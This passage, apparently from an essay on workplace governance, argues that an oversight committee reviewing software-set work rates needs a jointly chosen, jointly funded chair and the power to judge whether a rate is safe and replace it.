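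The company could undermine the committee by choosing and paying its chair, who would then have a reason to please the company. Both sides should have to agree on the chair and share the cost, perhaps with the union or a public fund paying the workers' part. Less obviously, the company could undermine the committee by limiting it to checking whether the site manager followed the steps. The committee would then have to approve a harmful rate as long as the reply was on time and the log was complete. It needs the power to consider whether a rate of 108 is safe and, if it isn't, to set a different rate that the software will apply.
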